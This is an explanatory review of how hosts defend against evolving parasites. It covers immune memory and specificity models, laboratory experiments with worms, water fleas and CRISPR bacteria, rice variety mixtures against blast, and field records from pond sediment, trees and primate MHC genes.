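Skin, mucus and stomach acid keep most microbes out. Innate immunity, a set of inherited defences, can act within minutes or hours against those that get in. Its receptors bind to features shared by large groups of microbes, such as components of bacterial cell walls. A bacterium could in principle escape by changing its wall, but the wall holds it together, and most changes large enough to hide it would also cripple it, so a fast mutation rate is of little help.

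The same principle explains why some antibodies work against many strains of a fast-changing virus. Schnaack and Nourmohammad point out that most of these antibodies bind to a part of the virus that hardly varies, rather than binding loosely to many shapes. That part hardly varies because mutations there seriously harm the virus.

Innate immunity can be enough by itself. Deep-sea anglerfishes have lost adaptive immunity altogether, yet Boehm and Giorgetti call them highly successful, probably thanks to strengthened innate defences. But most vertebrates seem to need both systems. People born with a serious defect in either fall ill.

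A host can run a defence all the time or switch it on only when it detects a parasite. Waiting saves resources, but the response may then take hours or days to build up. Kamiya, Oña and colleagues (2016), in *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence*, used simulated hosts to test how this choice changes when the parasite evolves too. Each host had one receptor for detecting parasites and two weapons for killing them, and it could activate the weapons permanently or only after detection.

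When parasites could evolve to evade the receptor, they became more diverse and harder to detect, and hosts came to rely more on permanent defence. Parasites that evolved to resist one of the weapons did not cause this shift. In this model, permanent defence helps when detection is unreliable, but if the weapons are useless, hosts do better to save their resources and tolerate the infection. The simulation was inspired by insects and other invertebrates and reduced their immunity to four proteins, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

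### How closely memory should fit

Memory that fits last year's pathogen perfectly may miss this year's. Schnaack and Nourmohammad describe the strength with which a memory receptor binds as

E(d) = α exp(−(αd)²)

where *d* is the distance between the remembered version of the pathogen and the present one, and *α* is how specific the receptor is. A high *α* gives strong binding over a narrow range. If the pathogen hasn't changed, a receptor with *α* = 4 binds with strength 4, and one with *α* = 2 with strength 2. At a distance of 0.5, the first has fallen to 0.07 and the second only to 0.74. The specific receptor was twice as good and is now ten times worse.

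They then looked for the memory that serves an animal best over many infections with a pathogen that keeps changing. The best memory depended on how much the pathogen changed between infections, measured as a percentage of the range that the most specific receptors can cover.

| Change between infections | Best memory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 20% | As specific as possible | Strong protection |
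| About 20–60% | Broader, with weaker binding | Useful for several infections, but less so each time |
| Over about 60% | None worth using | A new response each time |

Broad immune memory may react to a changed pathogen strongly enough to suppress a new response but too weakly to clear the infection. Immunologists call this original antigenic sin, and it seems to have affected many middle-aged people in the 2013–14 influenza season. In the model, protection is best when memory gets less of a head start as pathogens change faster, so that a new response can begin sooner.

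Animals face both slowly and quickly evolving pathogens, and when they meet one they can't tell which kind it is. When the model included a wide range of evolutionary speeds, the best solution was a mixture of very specific receptors and receptors about half as specific, with few in between. Schnaack and Nourmohammad say this mixture resembles two types of memory B cell, one that binds broadly and weakly and another that binds narrowly and strongly.

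They also cite experiments in which germinal centres produced memory cells mainly at an early stage, before the receptors had become very specific. This timing would keep memory broad, but a 2025 study of human B cells, *Long-term B cell memory emerges at uniform relative rates*, found evidence against it. Memory cells and antibody-producing cells differed in their average number of mutations across the whole sample, but not among cells descended from the same ancestor. This suggests that a cell's chances of becoming one or the other stay constant throughout. The overall difference arose because some families of cells had both more mutations and a different mix of cell types. The mathematics of the best strategy still holds, but it is less clear that human bodies carry it out in the way the model's makers had in mind.

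The best kind of memory also depends on lifespan. In the model, a fairly short-lived animal does well with broad memory that lasts for life. A long-lived animal does better with specific memory that it keeps renewing, because the pathogens it meets have changed too much for broad, lifelong memory to work well. The limited evidence for this is that the receptors of memory cells resemble those of untrained cells more closely in mice than in people. Schnaack and Nourmohammad acknowledge that two species are a weak test and call for wider comparisons. They also found that memory suited to a short life performs badly if the animal lives longer, which they suggest may contribute to the decline of immunity in old age.

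### Missed infections and false alarms

An immune system can fail by ignoring an infection or by attacking when there is none. Changing how readily it reacts can reduce one error but usually increases the other. *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history* (Downie, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) models this trade-off. Here "specificity" means the share of harmless signals that the immune system ignores, which differs from Schnaack and Nourmohammad's use of the term. Sensitivity is the share of infections to which it responds.

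Suppose a missed infection kills an animal 30% of the time, a false alarm kills it 10% of the time, and nothing else kills it. A sensitive immune system detects 90% of infections but raises a false alarm in 50% of uninfected animals. A more specific one detects only 60% of infections but raises a false alarm in only 10% of uninfected animals. Which system keeps more animals alive depends on how common infection is.

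| Share of animals infected | Deaths with the sensitive system | Deaths with the specific system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 3.2% |

With these invented numbers, the sensitive system is better when more than about 31% of animals are infected. Below that, it does more damage through false alarms than it prevents by catching infections.

False alarms cause harm in real diseases as well as in models. Downie and colleagues mention severe dengue, in which antibodies and T cells that react too broadly contribute to the damage, and suggest that similar reactions may explain why infections sometimes trigger autoimmune disease.

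The best balance between sensitivity and specificity is harder to find when the risk of infection changes with age. In the model, an animal keeps the same settings all its life, so a species has to compromise if its young are often infected and its adults rarely are. Selection favours the settings that suit the age contributing most to population growth, which tends to be the early years in species that reproduce heavily. Heavy reproduction therefore favours a sensitive system when infection is most common in the young, and a specific one when it is most common in adults.

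Downie and colleagues applied the model to 298 sets of population data from 129 species, mostly vertebrates. Later maturity favoured sensitivity when the risk of infection fell at maturity and specificity when it rose. When the risk instead changed gradually with age, late maturity had no effect, and the effect of a long reproductive life reversed. When the risk was the same at every age, lifespan and reproduction made no difference.

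Comparisons between species have found no consistent link between lifespan and immunity, possibly because most of them left out how the risk of infection varies with age. The model leaves out parasite evolution and assumes every species has the same risks of dying from a missed infection or a false alarm. It can explain why a simple rule fails, but it can't show which real species should have the more sensitive immune system.

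### Whether a longer life calls for more immunity

Longer-lived animals have more years in which to benefit from immunity, but Miller, White and Boots (2007), in *Host Life Span and the Evolution of Resistance Characteristics*, found that they should invest more in it only for some kinds of defence. In their models, longer-lived hosts without acquired immunity generally invested more in resistance. When hosts could become immune after an infection, the best investment could increase or decrease as lifespan increased.

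The longer hosts lived, the more they benefited from making acquired immunity last. But their investment in the chance of acquiring it rose with lifespan only up to a point and then fell.

Best and Hoyle (2013), in *The evolution of costly acquired immune memory*, explain why investment in immune memory falls at long lifespans. Suppose each recovery gives an animal a 20% chance of permanent immunity. An animal that catches the disease three times in its life has a 49% chance of becoming immune, and one that catches it twenty times has a 99% chance. If the animals could raise the 20% to 50% by having fewer offspring, the first animal's chance would rise from 49% to 88%, while the second's would barely change. Very short-lived animals also gain little, because they die before they can make much use of immunity. Investment is therefore greatest at intermediate lifespans.

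If immunity fades, a long-lived animal has to acquire it repeatedly, so a high chance of acquiring it becomes valuable again. Best and Hoyle found that long-lived hosts invested most in acquired immunity when it faded at a moderate rate. The parasite in their model never evolves, but one that changed its appearance would have much the same effect as fading memory. Permanent immunity is therefore a poor assumption for a long-lived host facing a fast-evolving parasite, which weakens the case for low investment.

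In the same model, immunity was most worthwhile against parasites that sterilised their hosts and killed at a moderate rate. A very deadly parasite leaves few survivors to become immune.

This is consistent with the finding by Bruns and colleagues that resistance genes can spread faster in long-lived hosts. They measured how quickly a given resistance gene takes over, whereas these models calculate how much immunity is worth having given its drawbacks.

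### Other designs

Shuffled receptors evolved at least twice. Lampreys and hagfish, which are jawless vertebrates, build theirs from a family of proteins unrelated to the one jawed vertebrates use. They copy pieces of DNA into an incomplete gene, and researchers have found no random letters added where the pieces join. The variety in their receptors therefore comes entirely from inherited pieces, and Boehm and Giorgetti suggest that this may make it easier to prevent the immune system from attacking the body.

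The freshwater snail *Biomphalaria glabrata* is a host of *Schistosoma mansoni*, a parasitic worm that goes on to infect people. The snail has no B cells, T cells or antibodies, but its blood contains recognition proteins called FREPs. These proteins differ from one snail to the next, and one snail can make up to 45 forms of a single type, FREP3.

Moné, Gourbal and colleagues (2010), in *A Large Repertoire of Parasite Epitopes Matched by a Large Repertoire*, tested whether these proteins bind to the worm. They mixed snail plasma with extracts of worm larvae and examined the clumps that formed. The clumps contained FREPs and mucins, worm proteins that also vary greatly between individuals. When they used antibodies to pull the mucins out of the mixture, FREPs came with them, as did another snail protein from a family that helps cells engulf or surround invaders. This is good evidence that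 the snail's varied proteins bind to the worm's, but it doesn't prove that the binding protects the snail.

It is still unclear how a snail produces so many forms. Lu, Loker and colleagues (2020) found 39 FREP genes of all types in its genome (*Genomic and transcriptional analysis of genes containing fibrinogen and IgSF domains*), too few to account for 45 forms of FREP3 alone. Moné and colleagues attribute the rest to changes in the snail's body cells. Insects have their own varied protein family, Dscam, which *From Biomphalaria glabrata to Drosophila melanogaster and Anopheles gambiae* reviews together with FREPs.

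The snail also has something like memory. *Coordination of humoral immune factors dictates compatibility* reports that susceptible snails can become resistant for a while after exposure to weakened worms or to worms that can't infect them, and that the resistance extends in part to related parasites. However, a 2023 review, *Exploring the immune interactions between Oncomelania hupensis and Schistosoma japonicum*, classes the snail's defences against the worm as entirely innate. Nobody has shown that a snail selects and multiplies the cells whose FREPs work best, the step that makes the vertebrate system a search.

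Related snails have taken different routes. *A genome sequence for Biomphalaria pfeifferi* reports 55 FREPs in that species, but only one in *Bulinus truncatus*.

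## Laboratory and farm experiments on recombination and diversity

Immune cells protect only the animal that carries them, but in mathematical models, diversity and recombination (the reshuffling of genes through sex) could protect a whole population. Biologists have tested both in worms, water fleas, bacteria and rice.

### Sex against an evolving parasite

Males bear no young, so a mother who produces sons and daughters in equal numbers has only half as many offspring-bearing descendants as one who produces only daughters. Sexual reproduction must bring some benefit that offsets this disadvantage, and escape from parasites is one candidate.

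In *Running with the Red Queen* (2011), Morran, Schmidt and colleagues tested this with the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilise their own eggs or mate with a male, which is called outcrossing. The team set up five populations that could only self-fertilise, five that could only outcross, and five of ordinary worms, which outcrossed about 20–30% of the time. They treated all of them with a chemical that causes mutations, to give selection variation to act on.

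The parasite was *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill a worm within 24 hours of being eaten. The researchers divided worms from each population among three conditions. Some were never exposed to the bacterium, and others were exposed to an unchanging strain in every generation. The rest were exposed to bacteria that could evolve, because the researchers collected bacteria from worms that had died within 24 hours and used them to infect the next generation. The experiment ran for 30 worm generations.

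Every self-fertilising population that faced the evolving bacterium died out within 20 generations. All the other populations survived, including the self-fertilising ones that faced the unchanging strain, so the bacterium's ability to evolve, and not just its deadliness, must have contributed to the extinctions.

Outcrossing among the ordinary worms rose from 20% to over 70% in the first eight generations, whether or not the bacterium could evolve. It then stayed high in worms exposed to the evolving strain, but fell in those exposed to the unchanging strain, back to the level of worms that had never encountered a parasite. Sex apparently no longer gave a net benefit once the worms had adapted to a parasite that wasn't evolving.

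To see which side had changed, the team also exposed worms from before and after the experiment to bacteria from both times. The evolved bacteria killed more of the original worms than the original bacteria did. Deaths among self-fertilising worms more than tripled in ten generations. The ordinary worms died at about the same rate at the end as at the start, although the evolved bacteria killed more of their ancestors than of them. Both sides had evolved without either gaining an advantage, as in Red Queen dynamics. The worms that always outcrossed had fewer deaths at the end than at the start.

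Later experiments with the same two species narrowed the conditions under which the parasite favours outcrossing. Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016), in *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, found that the parasite raised outcrossing in genetically varied populations but not in inbred ones, which have little variation for recombination to shuffle. Lynch, Penley and Morran (2018), in *Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization*, found that new parasite strains that did not coevolve with the worms favoured outcrossing only for a time. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, reported that the parasite also has to be very harmful to keep self-fertilisation from taking over.

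Experiments with a different bacterium had the opposite result. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing* (2013), Masri, Schulte and colleagues let the worms coevolve with *Bacillus thuringiensis* in two independent experiments, and males became rarer in both. The infection put males at a direct disadvantage. Outcrossing can therefore decline even when it is a good defence, if the parasite removes the males it depends on.

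Auld, Tinkler and Tinsley (2016), in *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites*, looked for the benefit of sex using animals and parasites from a Scottish pond. The water flea *Daphnia magna* clones itself for much of the year, then mates and produces eggs that can survive the winter. Its parasite, the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*, sterilises it. In June 2013 the researchers collected healthy females carrying sexual eggs. After releasing those eggs, the females went back to cloning, so each mother supplied both sexual and clonal offspring. The team bred the resulting 21 families in the laboratory for three generations to even out differences in the mothers' condition. They then exposed eight groups of eight animals from each line to parasites collected in 2013, and another eight groups to parasites collected from the same pond a year later.

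The 2013 parasites infected sexual and clonal offspring at rates so similar that chance could explain the difference. The 2014 parasites infected 46% of the clonal offspring and 15% of the sexual ones. They were no more infectious overall than the 2013 parasites, but they infected different hosts. A clone's resistance to the 2013 parasites gave no indication of its resistance to the 2014 parasites. A matching model predicts this pattern.

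Infection sterilises the host, so 54% of the clonal offspring could still breed, compared with 85% of the sexual offspring, a 1.6-fold advantage for sex. This is a large advantage for one year of parasite evolution, but not quite enough to offset a full twofold disadvantage of producing males. Its size also depends on the parasite dose, which the researchers chose. The experiment covered only one pond and one pair of years, and clones there would not normally survive the winter to encounter the next year's parasites.

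### Bacteria with different memories of one virus

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas. When a virus attacks, a bacterium can store a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, in its own DNA. It then cuts up any viral DNA that matches a spacer. Unlike people, bacteria pass this immune memory on to their descendants. Yet a virus can escape a spacer with a single mutation in the matching stretch, so one spacer is weak protection.

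It was therefore surprising when *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system* (van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues, 2016) reported that a virus died out within five days in all six cultures of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a working CRISPR system. The virus lasted the full 30 days in six cultures whose CRISPR system the researchers had disabled. They suspected that the cells were protecting one another, because different cells in a culture tend to store different pieces of the virus.

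To test this, they grew 48 immune clones alone or in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or all 48. They adjusted the number of cultures so that every clone appeared equally often at each level of variety. Each culture also contained an equal quantity of a competitor strain, which resists the virus by changing its surface. The researchers added a billion viruses and followed the cultures for three days.

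The virus stayed abundant in 44 of the 48 single-clone cultures, and escape mutants, which could overcome the clone, appeared in 43 of them within two days. The virus persisted less often in mixtures with more clones, and it always died out quickly in the 48-clone mixtures. The researchers found no escape mutants in mixtures of 24 or 48 clones, although such mutants had appeared against nearly all the same clones when each was grown alone.

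A mixture might do well only because it is more likely to include one unbeatable clone. No escape mutant ever appeared against five of the clones, three of which carried more than one spacer against the virus. The team therefore compared each mixture with the best of its own clones grown alone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50% in competition with the other strain. An experiment with 44 clones of another bacterium, *Streptococcus thermophilus*, gave similar results. In the simulations in *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems*, the virus usually died out above a threshold of spacer diversity and rarely did below it.

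A virus with a gene that disables the CRISPR system itself persisted however many clones the researchers mixed, because all 48 memories rely on that system. This is a real case of the weakness in the earlier example of five defences that all depend on one signalling molecule.

### Slower spread and harder adaptation

Diversity can protect hosts in two ways. It slows a parasite's spread, even if the parasite never evolves, because fewer of the hosts it reaches are susceptible. It can also make adaptation harder, because each new mutation gives the parasite access to only a small part of the population.

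The two were linked in the *Pseudomonas* cultures. No cell was susceptible to the original virus, so the virus needed an escape mutation to spread. In a single-clone culture, that mutation let it infect half the cells. The other half were the competitor strain. In a 48-clone mixture, the mutation let it infect only about 1% of the cells. A mutant with so few hosts leaves few descendants, so a second mutation has few chances to arise.

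Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, separated the two effects. They kept half of the bacteria fully susceptible and divided the resistant half among one, two, four or eight types, each with its own spacer. The original virus could infect half of the cells in every mixture, so any difference had to come from how easily it adapted. They added about 300 viruses to each of 96 cultures per mixture. The virus always spread, but it evolved to escape in fewer cultures as the number of types rose.

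Their model shows why. If resistant hosts make up a fraction *f* of the population and are divided equally among *n* types, a virus with *i* escape mutations can infect a fraction (1 − *f*) + *f* × *i*/*n* of all hosts. Each escape mutation reduces the virus's rate of reproduction by a fraction *c*. The table shows the net effect of the first mutation on the virus when half the hosts are resistant and *c* is 20%, one of the values they used.

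| Types of resistance | Hosts open to a virus with one escape mutation | Its spread compared with the original virus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 60% faster |
| 2 | 75% | 20% faster |
| 4 | 63% | the same |
| 8 | 56% | 10% slower |

More types also give the virus more places where a useful mutation can occur, about eight times as many with eight types as with one. In the model, however, the smaller benefit from each mutation always outweighed this increase.

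The benefit shrinks if hosts of the same type live close together. A virus released from one host then mostly lands on others of the same type, so a population with eight types in eight separate clusters is less protected than one with the same types mixed together.

### When partial resistance helps the parasite

Chabas and colleagues also varied the share of resistant hosts while keeping to one type of resistance. They tested eight clones separately, raising the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with 96 cultures per step. The virus evolved to escape most often when an intermediate share of the bacteria was resistant.

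Suppose each infection would cause 2.5 more in a fully susceptible population. If 60% of hosts are resistant, each causes only one more, and if more than 60% are, the original virus can't sustain an epidemic. When 10% of hosts are resistant, the virus spreads easily without escaping resistance, and an escape mutation that makes it less fit tends to disappear. When 90% are resistant, an outbreak ends after 1.3 infections on average, so the virus has little opportunity to mutate. At 70%, the average outbreak reaches four infections, and a mutant that arises during one of them can spread through the whole population. In the model, a virus was usually most likely to take hold by evolving when resistance was near the 60% threshold.

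A single defence that covers part of a population can favour viruses that overcome it, even while reducing infections in the short run.

Whether defences are spread across hosts or stacked in each one also matters. Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024), in *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, compared these arrangements in cultures where 90% of the bacteria were resistant. In some cultures, half of the resistant cells carried spacer A and half carried spacer B. In others, every resistant cell carried both. In a third arrangement, some resistant cells carried both spacers and the rest carried only one.

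The virus adapted least often when every resistant cell carried both spacers. An escape mutation at one site arises in about one in 3.6 million copies of the virus, so two independent mutations should arise together in only about one in 13 trillion. When cells carry a single spacer, the virus can defeat that defence, multiply, and then acquire the second mutation. Viruses that could defeat both spacers appeared most often in the mixture of A cells and B cells, where no cell carried both. Cultures that combined double and single defences did better than that mixture in one version, but in the other the difference was too small to detect.

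For a given set of defences, then, putting all of them in every host worked better than dividing them among hosts. Some earlier models had favoured dividing them, partly because they left out the chance that a small parasite population dies out before it adapts. Gandon and colleagues cite a similar result with broccoli plants that make toxins against the diamondback moth. Plants with two toxins lost some of their advantage when plants with only one of those toxins grew at the same time. Combining defences is still vulnerable to a rare mutation that defeats several at once.

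### Hosts that were not slow

The hosts in these laboratory experiments all breed much faster than an elephant or an oak, because researchers need many generations to observe evolution. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) reviewed experiments with bacteria and their viruses and found that the bacteria frequently win, so the host may well be the faster side in these contests. The reasons may not apply to long-lived hosts. A bacterium can often become resistant by losing or altering the surface molecule a virus attaches to, while the virus has to gain the ability to attach to something new, and more mutations can disable an existing function than create a new one. Bacteria also have large populations. Dennehy cites an estimate that, in one laboratory set-up, a virus that could infect the resistant bacteria would take more than seven years to appear.

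The worm experiment also limited the bacterium's speed advantage. The bacteria could divide many times during one worm generation, but the researchers selected the deadliest ones only once in that time.

Even a parasite with no advantage in speed can overcome uniform resistance. In *Is host-schistosome coevolution going anywhere?*, Webster, Shrivastava and colleagues (2007) studied *Biomphalaria glabrata*, the FREP-making snail, and its parasitic worm, which they passed through both snails and mice in each generation. They kept the worms with snails bred for resistance, with susceptible snails, or with a mixture of the two. The susceptible snails had the highest infection rate at first, but three generations later the resistant snails did. The worms' infection rate also rose in the mixed group, but less clearly.

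These experiments support the idea that recombination and diversity make it harder for a parasite to adapt. They can't show whether these effects are strong enough to save a host whose parasites go through thousands of generations for each of its own.

### Mixed rice in Yunnan

Rice is a better test of speed in one respect, because a field of rice can't evolve during the growing season but the fungus that causes rice blast can. Farmers in Yunnan, in southwestern China, grow glutinous rice, which sells for a high price but is very susceptible to blast. Zhu Youyong and colleagues worked with them to plant rows of it between rows of a resistant hybrid, and published the results in *Nature* in 2000. Rice Today's *Mix and interplant* reports that blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe and its yield 89% higher than without the hybrid. The trial covered 3,300 hectares in 1999, according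 to agro.biodiver.se's *Feet of clay* (2007). Berkelaar's *Increased Yields, Less Disease* (2004) reports that farmers had stopped using fungicide by the end of the two-year experiment.

A later experiment gave much the same result for blast on the panicles, the grain-bearing parts of the plant. In *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) added one row of glutinous rice after every fourth row of hybrid rice. Panicle blast fell by more than 90% on the glutinous rice and by 30–40% on the hybrid.

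Most of the protection for the glutinous rice probably came from slower spread of the disease. Only two varieties were grown, and the hybrid was resistant, so a spore from a glutinous plant had a good chance of landing on a hybrid and dying. Fang, Zhou and colleagues found in *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control* that protection increased with the share of hybrid plants. Protection was complete against panicle blast at about 12 hybrid plants per glutinous plant, and against leaf blast at about 15.

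The hybrid's gain is harder to explain this way, because its new neighbours were more susceptible than it was. Perhaps the two varieties host different strains of the fungus, and each variety blocks the spread of the other's strains. The planting pattern may also have changed conditions in the field. The glutinous plants stood 35–40 cm above the hybrid, where they could dry more quickly, and blast needs moisture to infect a plant.

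Disease control accounted for only part of the gains in yield. During a drought in Sichuan in 2001, blast was rare even on susceptible rice, yet mixed fields produced 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare more than fields of hybrid alone. After a rainstorm, glutinous rice grown by itself fell over, while the plants in mixed fields stayed upright. *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China* also describes this physical support as an important advantage, based on a field experiment in Yunnan.

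By 2002, farmers were using the method on more than 200,000 hectares. That suggests it worked for them, though Rice Today also credits a campaign in which officials trained farmers and made sure seed was available. Not every pair of varieties controlled blast, as Berkelaar notes, so the varieties in a mixture have to differ in the right ways. A two-year trial can't show how long the hybrid would stay resistant once it covered so much land.

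### Diverse and uniform populations compared

Across many kinds of host, diversity has a modest average benefit. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 2,004 measurements from 102 studies of crops and other hosts. They found that diversity protected hosts overall, but the strength of the effect varied significantly with the kind of host and study. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* points out that the link between diversity and the size of epidemics was not statistically significant in their analysis.

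*Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* combined 211 measurements from 48 studies, mainly of animals. On average, parasites did 0.29 standard deviations worse in more diverse populations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.57). If results follow a normal distribution, parasites do better in the average uniform population than in about 61% of diverse ones. A single study could easily miss a difference of that size.

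One argument for diversity is that it prevents occasional catastrophes, even where it does little to reduce average parasite success. The same analysis found no effect on how much parasite success varied, but the estimate was imprecise. Variation relative to the mean could have been anywhere from 26% lower to 42% higher in diverse populations than in less diverse ones.

Differences between the parasites may explain the contrast with the 48-clone mixtures. According to van Houte and colleagues, theory and data suggest that diversity can be especially effective when each parasite type can infect only a few host types and a parasite that attacks the wrong host dies. The virus in their cultures met both conditions. A varied population does much less to hinder a parasite that can infect most hosts, or that can survive a failed attempt and try another.

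## Field records of hosts that survived and hosts that did not

Laboratory experiments can show that diversity slows a parasite down, but not how often it has saved a host in the wild. Biologists need records of both host and parasite over many years to learn that, and these are rare because most parasites leave nothing to test decades later.

### Water fleas and parasites revived from pond mud

The water flea *Daphnia magna* and its bacterial parasite *Pasteuria ramosa*, the pair from the Scottish pond, are an exception. The water flea's winter eggs and the bacterium's spores sink into the mud and can survive there for decades. *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that revived both.

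The team took two mud cores from a shallow Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimetre slices, each covering two to four years. The oldest slice was at most 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from each slice and exposed them to parasites from the same slice, from the one below (the hosts' past) and from the one above (their future).

On average, parasites from the water fleas' own time infected 65% of them, compared with 55% for parasites from the past and 57% for parasites from the future. The parasites seem to have lost some of their ability to infect earlier hosts as they adapted to later ones, as a matching model predicts. If they had been steadily improving, the future parasites should have infected the most hosts, as they have in some cultures of bacteria and viruses.

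The pattern was fairly consistent, but the statistical evidence for it is modest. Parasites from the hosts' own time did better than earlier parasites at 10 of 13 depths and better than later ones at 11. The difference was clear in the core with three parasite samples per slice, but not in the core with one.

The thickness of the slices also matters, because each may hold 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. When the researchers simulated the contest one generation at a time, parasites from the near future did best, as expected if the parasite is always slightly behind the host. When they blended about 11 generations, parasites from the host's own time did best, and blending more flattened the peak. A field study can therefore miss these cycles by sampling at the wrong intervals.

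The parasite did make one lasting gain. Later parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more, but they didn't infect a larger share of hosts. The water fleas kept pace in resisting infection, but each infection harmed them more, so Red Queen dynamics in one trait don't show that a host is keeping pace overall.

Other records show that a host population can survive severe epidemics year after year. *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution* reports that in a Swiss lake, the same parasite infects 70–95% of the water fleas at the height of each summer epidemic, and an infected animal loses 80–90% of its remaining reproduction. *Rapid evolution of a large structural polymorphism during a bacterial epidemic* (Dexter, Angst and colleagues, 2025) traced susceptibility to one common strain back to a long stretch of a single chromosome.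 This stretch comes in three very different versions in the lake. The susceptible version became rarer during an epidemic but has never disappeared. Something must favour it at other times, but the researchers don't yet know what.

In *Balancing Selection for Pathogen Resistance Reveals an Intercontinental Signature*, Bourgeois, Fields and colleagues (2021) found similar variety in resistance within water flea populations on several continents. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively followed clones of a New Zealand snail and its parasitic worms for five years and found evidence that rare clones had an advantage.

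### Trees

Water fleas and snails breed quickly, so we can learn little from these records about hosts that breed much more slowly than their parasites. An oak, for example, can live for several hundred years and has no antibodies.

Trees can wall off infected tissue and regrow from other buds. Tobias and Guest (2014), in *Tree immunity*, proposed that trees also rely on the number and arrangement of their defence genes and on mutations that build up over a long life. The arrangement matters because many resistance genes sit in clusters of near-copies, where copying errors can easily add or alter a gene.

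Plomion, Aury and colleagues (2018), in *Oak genome reveals facets of long lifespan*, found good support for the idea about numbers. Two large groups of genes, most of them for receptors that help detect pathogens, make up 9% of the oak's genes, about twice the share in other plants. The oak has more than 2,300 of these genes, whereas the innate immune system of mammals has only several dozen receptors for detecting microbes, according to Balint‐Kurti, in *The immunity paradox*. Plomion and colleagues also found that, of the 15 gene families that had grown most strikingly in trees compared with herbaceous plants, ten were for receptors of this kind.

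The longest-lived trees don't fit the pattern, however. Bristlecone pines can live for nearly 5,000 years, but *A reference genome sequence for the exceptionally long-lived Great Basin bristlecone pine* (Neale, Zimin and colleagues, 2026) reports only 403 complete genes of one major resistance type in this species. The much shorter-lived loblolly pine has 954. The comparison covers only five conifers, and bristlecones grow on cold, dry mountains where they probably meet fewer pathogens. But numbers also vary widely among the oak's relatives. *Genomic insights into Castanopsis carlesii and Castanea henryi* reports from 215 to 1,040 in 12 species of the beech-oak family. Some trees live long without a large set of resistance genes, though having one may help.

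The evidence on mutations is weaker still. A mutation in a bud passes to everything that grows from it, so the branches of an old tree differ genetically. *Genetic diversity within a tree and alternative indexes for different evolutionary effects* presents the hypothesis that these differences could make defensive chemicals vary from branch to branch and so reduce pest damage. Plomion and colleagues sampled branches that a century-old oak had formed at ages 15, 47 and 85, and found 46 mutations. They looked for 19 of these in acorns and found nine, so a tree can pass on changes acquired during its life, whereas people can't pass on their immune memory.

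Few of those mutations are likely to affect defence. If each of the 2,300 receptor genes has about 3,000 coding letters, together they make up about 1% of the oak's genome, so on average fewer than one of the 46 mutations would fall in them. The true number of mutations is probably much higher, because the method misses those present in only a few cells.

No one has found that trees multiply the cells with the most useful mutations, as our bodies do with B cells. Satake, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with time not growth rate*, studied four large trees in Borneo and found no sign that selection had favoured or removed mutations within a tree. Long-lived plants also tend to have lower mutation rates per year, which *Accelerated growth increases the somatic epimutation rate in trees* takes as a sign that they have evolved ways to limit harmful mutations. If mutation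 were one of their main defences, we would expect higher rates.

Trees may also get help from organisms that reproduce as fast as their enemies. Fungi live inside the healthy leaves of every tree that researchers have examined. Arnold, Mejía and colleagues (*Fungal endophytes limit pathogen damage in a tropical tree*, 2003) found 344 kinds in 126 cacao leaves. They then raised 70 cacao seedlings almost free of fungi, sprayed some leaves on each with a mixture of seven fungal species, and infected some of the sprayed and unsprayed leaves with a major cacao pathogen. Infected leaves died 2.8 times as often if they had not been sprayed. Including both dead leaves and damage to surviving ones, the unsprayed leaves lost 32% of their working area to the pathogen and the sprayed leaves lost 14%.

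The researchers had chosen fungi that inhibited pathogens in a dish, and the plants were only a few months old, so the experiment shows what such fungi can do rather than what they usually do for an old tree. *The defensive role of foliar endophytic fungi for a South American tree* (González-Teuber, 2016) provides some support from the field. It found less damage where the most common fungi were more abundant, although the fungi might simply grow better in healthier leaves. Trees acquire these fungi from their surroundings as each new leaf grows, rather than inheriting them from a parent, so a tree's defences could change within a season. But selection favours fungi that reproduce well, whether or not they protect the tree, and many are close relatives of pathogens.

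### Ancient variety in primate immune genes

In vertebrates, the clearest trace of a long contest between hosts and pathogens is in the genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), called HLA in humans. Many of these genes encode molecules that hold protein fragments on the cell surface, where T cells can detect them. Each version of a molecule holds some fragments better than others. A virus may therefore mutate so that the most common version no longer displays its fragments, but the mutation may give it no advantage in a person with different versions.

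*A systematic review of T cell epitopes* reports 37,516 human versions of the fragment-displaying genes by November 2023, many of them rare or nearly identical. Human DNA varies more than 70 times as much near the main fragment-displaying genes as it does across the genome as a whole, according to *Ancient trans-species polymorphism at the Major Histocompatibility Complex in primates* (Fortier and Pritchard, 2025).

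Some of this variety is older than the human species. For most human genes, two versions trace back to a common ancestor about two million years ago. Fortier and Pritchard looked for versions that had survived the splits between primate species. They compared two versions of a gene from each of two species to see which were most closely related. Normally the two human versions are closest to each other. If a human version is closer to a monkey version, the two lineages probably already existed in the species' common ancestor. For one gene, *DQB1*, they found strong evidence of this kind linking humans with African and Asian monkeys, whose ancestors separated from ours about 31 million years ago.

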